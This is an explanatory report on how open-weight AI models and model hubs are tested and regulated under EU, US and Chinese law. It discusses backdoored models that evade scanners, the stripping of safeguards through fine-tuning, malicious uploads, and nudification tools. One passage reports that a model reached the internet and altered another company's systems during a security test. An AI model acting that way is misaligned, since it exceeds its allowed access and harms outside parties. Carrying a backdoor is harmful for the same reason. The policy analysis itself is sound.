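Burger King shows both the strength and the limits of this incentive. Its franchisees own individual outlets and pay to use the brand. Before the cards, their branches scored 4.9 points lower than company-run ones. A franchisee who cuts corners keeps the savings, while the whole chain shares the damage to its name. The gap shrank to 0.1 points once every branch had to show its own grade. Anyone who republishes a famous company's model faces a similar temptation.

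Before the grade cards, three-quarters of restaurants scored below an A, even though customers could choose whether to return and inspectors visited about twice a year. The inspectors couldn't fine restaurants, and could close one only for an emergency such as an infestation or after two consecutive scores below 60. So inspection without publicity or serious penalties hadn't achieved much either.

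A restaurant's popularity was a poor guide to its hygiene. Restaurants in the Zagat guide, which rates food, decor and service, had slightly better hygiene than average before the cards were introduced and slightly worse hygiene afterwards. Diners can judge the food but can't see hygiene problems such as a warm refrigerator.

Ratings sites can still make inspections more effective. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that putting San Francisco's official hygiene scores on Yelp, a customer review site, reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another. Intentions may not match actual purchases, but the finding on repeat warnings suggests that some restaurants changed their behaviour.

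Yelp's reviewers couldn't have produced the hygiene scores, and the city's own website would have reached fewer diners. Yelp and the city complemented each other, which fits the theory in *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns* that simple regulation can help buyers learn which sellers are good, and so give sellers more reason to protect their reputations.

### Applying this to model testing

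People in Oregon reportedly sprinkled cannabis samples with concentrated THC before testing, so regulators need secret shoppers to find out what is on the shelves. An inspector of open-weight AI models would have a large advantage, because they could download the same file as everyone else and use its hash to prove that the files match.

Payment would be a harder problem if developers chose and paid their own evaluators, as cannabis growers do. A regulator could instead assign evaluators and retest a random selection of the models they passed. It would also need to punish false results. Liability worked well in the experimental market for repairs because no seller could escape it, while TRUSTe's members had little reason to fear similar liability.

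Even an honest inspector can enforce a rule only if a test can detect violations. Health Canada's equipment could detect some pesticides at 0.01 micrograms per gram of cannabis, so regulators could check for them reliably. Nobody has a comparably reliable test for backdoors, so if a law required developers to use today's scanners, some backdoored models would also be certified. An attacker who knew how to evade the scanners would have good reason to apply for certification.

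## Legal texts: what the law requires of open models and hubs

Neither the EU nor the United States requires an official to approve an open-weight model before people can download it. Their laws require developers of the most powerful models to test them, and EU law also requires hubs to act on reports of illegal files. A publisher can therefore lawfully release a model that no one else has examined.

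### What the EU asks of open models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main rule, gives their developers four duties:

1. document how they trained and tested the model, and show this to regulators on request;
2. give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
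3. have a policy for complying with copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the training content.

Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the parameters and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Meta's Llama licences don't seem to qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users have to ask Meta for permission.

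Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that open models get this exemption partly because they already tend to be transparent. That is true of their parameters, but Chae and colleagues found that many publishers disclose little about their testing, and the exemption removes the duty to record test results.

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must also test how the models respond to attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developers can do the testing themselves.

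### When a modified model gets a new provider

Someone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computing power needed to train a model of a given size is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a modifier would have to train Llama on about five trillion more to reach the threshold. But removing its safeguards may take only a few hundred examples. The threshold is based on how much computing power a modification uses, regardless of how much more dangerous it makes the model.

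If nobody knows how much computing power the original model took to train, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^23 calculations, or a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). One modern graphics processor would take more than two years to do even the smaller number of calculations.

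### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule and became enforceable in August, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, lists the new dates for high-risk uses and the new bans.

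| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | enforcement of those duties |
| December 2, 2026 | bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
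| August 2, 2028 | rules for AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Act's most direct response to backdoors is in its high-risk rules. Companies that build high-risk systems will have to take appropriate measures against poisoned training data and tampered models. They will also need a written agreement with the supplier of any general-purpose model they use, setting out what information and help the supplier will give. The Act exempts publishers of other free components from such agreements, but not publishers of general-purpose models. A company making hiring software may therefore avoid models from anonymous accounts after December 2027. These rules don't protect people who download a model for their own use.

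### The ban on nudification tools

"Nudification" apps turn photographs of people into fake nude images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, prohibits the release of AI systems meant to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without "significant technical modification", unless they have reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

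The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to banned systems. But Alexandersson (2026) argues in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that it isn't obvious whether the ban covers sharing a model's parameters alone, because it concerns AI "systems" and a model is only one part of a system. Someone who adapts an open image model specifically to undress people would have a weaker defence.

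Hobbyists may have another defence, because the Act's definition of supplying a product covers free products only if they are supplied in the course of a commercial activity. It is also unclear whether removing a model's safeguards with a single command is a "significant technical modification". If it is, the original developer need not guard against it. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

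Alexandersson also writes that private individuals are no longer allowed to use these tools. That seems to be a misreading, because the ban on use applies to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude purely personal, non-professional use. National criminal law may still apply to someone who uses such a tool to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the day after the ban began that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but many of these sites operate from outside the EU, and fines won't deter operators nobody can find.

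Hugging Face is easier to reach. In July the watchdog AI Forensics tested nine of the most-used image-editing tools on the hub, and seven produced a fake nude in response to a simple request. Stan (2026) adds in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that only 3% of tools had any moderation, which must come from a larger sample. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities.

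These were working apps that ran in a web browser, so the ban fits them much better than it fits a file of parameters. However, when the ban took effect, the Commission sent questions to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta, and didn't announce any to Hugging Face.

### Software security and reported files

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most other duties start in December 2027. The law doesn't cover free and open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties, and regulators can't fine them for breaches. Hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself make a hub responsible for it.

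This law defines software as computer code, so it plainly covers a Python file that comes with a model, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers the parameters alone. Manufacturers will have to take care when they build open-source components into their products. The law therefore again makes the company that uses a model responsible for checking it, and imposes no obligations on most publishers.

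The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to hubs because they host other people's content. A hub must let anyone report illegal content and must explain its decisions to the uploaders affected. It isn't liable for an illegal file it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must act quickly to keep that protection. The DSA also forbids authorities from making hosts monitor everything users upload.

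*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas newer US and UK rules require sites to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. Those deadlines don't cover the models that make the images. The DSA's strictest duties, including yearly risk assessments, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users worldwide, so it probably falls below the threshold, although the DSA also counts visitors without accounts.

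### American and Chinese rules

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to share powerful new models with the government before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the resulting review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Companies take part voluntarily, though industry executives consider it risky to refuse.

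CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government still hadn't published the exact terms, so outsiders can't check them. Press reports agree that American open-weight models are exempt. Chinese ones seem to be exempt too, since Ramkumar's sources say the review covers only American models.

State law treats open and closed models alike. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. They must publish a report when they release the model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. New York's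 RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

China regulates AI services more than model files. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies that build such a service on another developer's model should choose one that the developer has registered. A Chinese laboratory must register the chatbot it offers at home, but the 2023 rules don't seem to cover a laboratory that only publishes model parameters for people abroad.

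### Three uploads

Three examples show who has to act under EU and US law: a frontier laboratory's new open-weight model, a small model whose safeguards a hobbyist has removed, and a malicious file from an anonymous account.

| Upload | Who must check it before download | Who answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory's model | the laboratory | the laboratory |
| Hobbyist's fine-tune | nobody, unless it may fall under a ban | the hobbyist, under general law, and any business that builds it into a product |
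| Anonymous malicious file | nobody | the uploader, if police can find them, and the hub, if it ignores a report |

EU law requires the laboratory to test its model for serious risks, and California law requires it to publish its assessments, but a laboratory that obeys both laws could still miss a backdoor. The EU can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. California can seek up to $1 million per violation.

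The hobbyist uses far too little computing power to have duties under the AI Act's model rules or the state laws. But a small company that builds the fine-tune into software it sells can be liable under the EU's new product liability rules if a defect in the software injures someone or destroys a consumer's data. Those rules apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. They exempt free software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the hobbyist probably wouldn't be liable under them. A victim of fraud committed with the model would have to pursue the fraudster.

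Spreading malware is a crime in both the EU and the United States, but no law required Hugging Face to scan the fake Privacy Filter before publishing it. Hugging Face removed it within about a day of HiddenLayer's examination, which was probably fast enough to comply with the DSA. People whose passwords it stole can sue the attacker once they find out who it is. The DSA also requires larger platforms to suspend users who repeatedly post illegal content, but this does little to stop an attacker who opens a new account each time, as the one behind the fake Qwen2 models did.

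### The case for reviewing open models

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that whether a developer publishes a model's parameters has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the parameters of the next version, 1.2, which would put that version outside the scope of review under the federal framework.

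The strongest reason to include open models is that their developers can't recall them, as Casper and colleagues point out, so a review after release would come too late.

Critics argue that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models. This is true, but the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and block the accounts responsible. A better answer is to test the open model after removing its safeguards, as the Singapore Consensus recommends.

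MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail. The technology reporter Tony Peng objects that a model's published parameters spread worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from a hub such as Hugging Face or run them on a large company's servers, both of which US law can reach. He argues that banned models would move to the dark web and become as unattractive to ordinary users as other goods there.

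Darknet markets suggest that both are partly right. Most people never buy drugs there, but Archetyp attracted more than 600,000 users. Its customers had to wait for the post, whereas a copied model arrives within hours and never runs out. A ban would probably keep a dangerous model away from ordinary businesses and casual users, but it would do much less against a determined criminal. How much it would help therefore depends on whether the danger comes from many careless users or a few skilled ones.

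Foreign hosting is a harder problem. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow shared dangers, such as biological weapons, and making safety checks a condition of selling in the US. That condition would give the US some leverage over a company with American customers, but almost none over a volunteer in another country who gives models away.

Small developers also object that they can't spread the cost of lawyers and tests over many customers as a large company can, so volunteers may stop publishing. The public would then lose some safety research, because outsiders can study open models without the developer's permission. Current thresholds avoid most of this harm by exempting nearly everyone, so the objection is stronger against a rule for all uploads than against MacCarthy's proposal to review the most capable models.

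### Duties for hubs

Lawmakers could regulate the hubs instead of each publisher, because so many models pass through a few websites. In 2024, Gorwa and Veale described these hubs as operating in a sort of regulatory vacuum between laws written for online content and laws written for AI. A model is both content, since it can reproduce illegal material from its training data, and a tool with many uses. Gorwa and Veale want hubs to get better at analysing models so that they can act as a "careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point".

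Shultz and colleagues go further and want hosts, app stores and payment companies to have a legal duty to look for and reduce risks, with liability for failing to prevent abuse. They would also extend the EU ban to the misuse of open-weight models. As evidence, they report that 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women, were depicted in or associated with deepfakes. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. For another 22, they found pages linking to a nudification tool beside the politician's name or portrait. This supports their argument for acting against the tools before someone makes the images.

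The cost of such duties depends on the test. If a full safety evaluation cost $1,000, evaluating all 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face would cost about $3.3 billion, a quarter of what Nvidia has agreed to pay for Hugging Face. Evaluating only the 2,875 models that received half of all downloads in the data from *Economies of Open Intelligence* would cost less than $3 million. A law could therefore require malware scans for every upload and fuller tests once a model becomes popular. Attackers who faked a high download count would then trigger the fuller tests. In the EU, lawmakers would have to reconcile compulsory scanning with the DSA's ban on general monitoring.

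Liability could also make hubs too cautious. A hub that risks a large fine for leaving a harmful model up, but nothing for deleting a useful one, will delete too many models. Security researchers would probably lose models they need, and some publishers would move to hubs with fewer checks. A right of appeal would help, and so would a rule protecting hubs that follow an agreed procedure.

Hubs could also have a duty to warn people who have already downloaded a dangerous file, much as a carmaker contacts owners during a recall. Hugging Face doesn't require an account for most downloads, so it couldn't contact many of these people directly unless it ended anonymous downloads. It could instead publish the file's hash, so that programs could check for it before loading a model.
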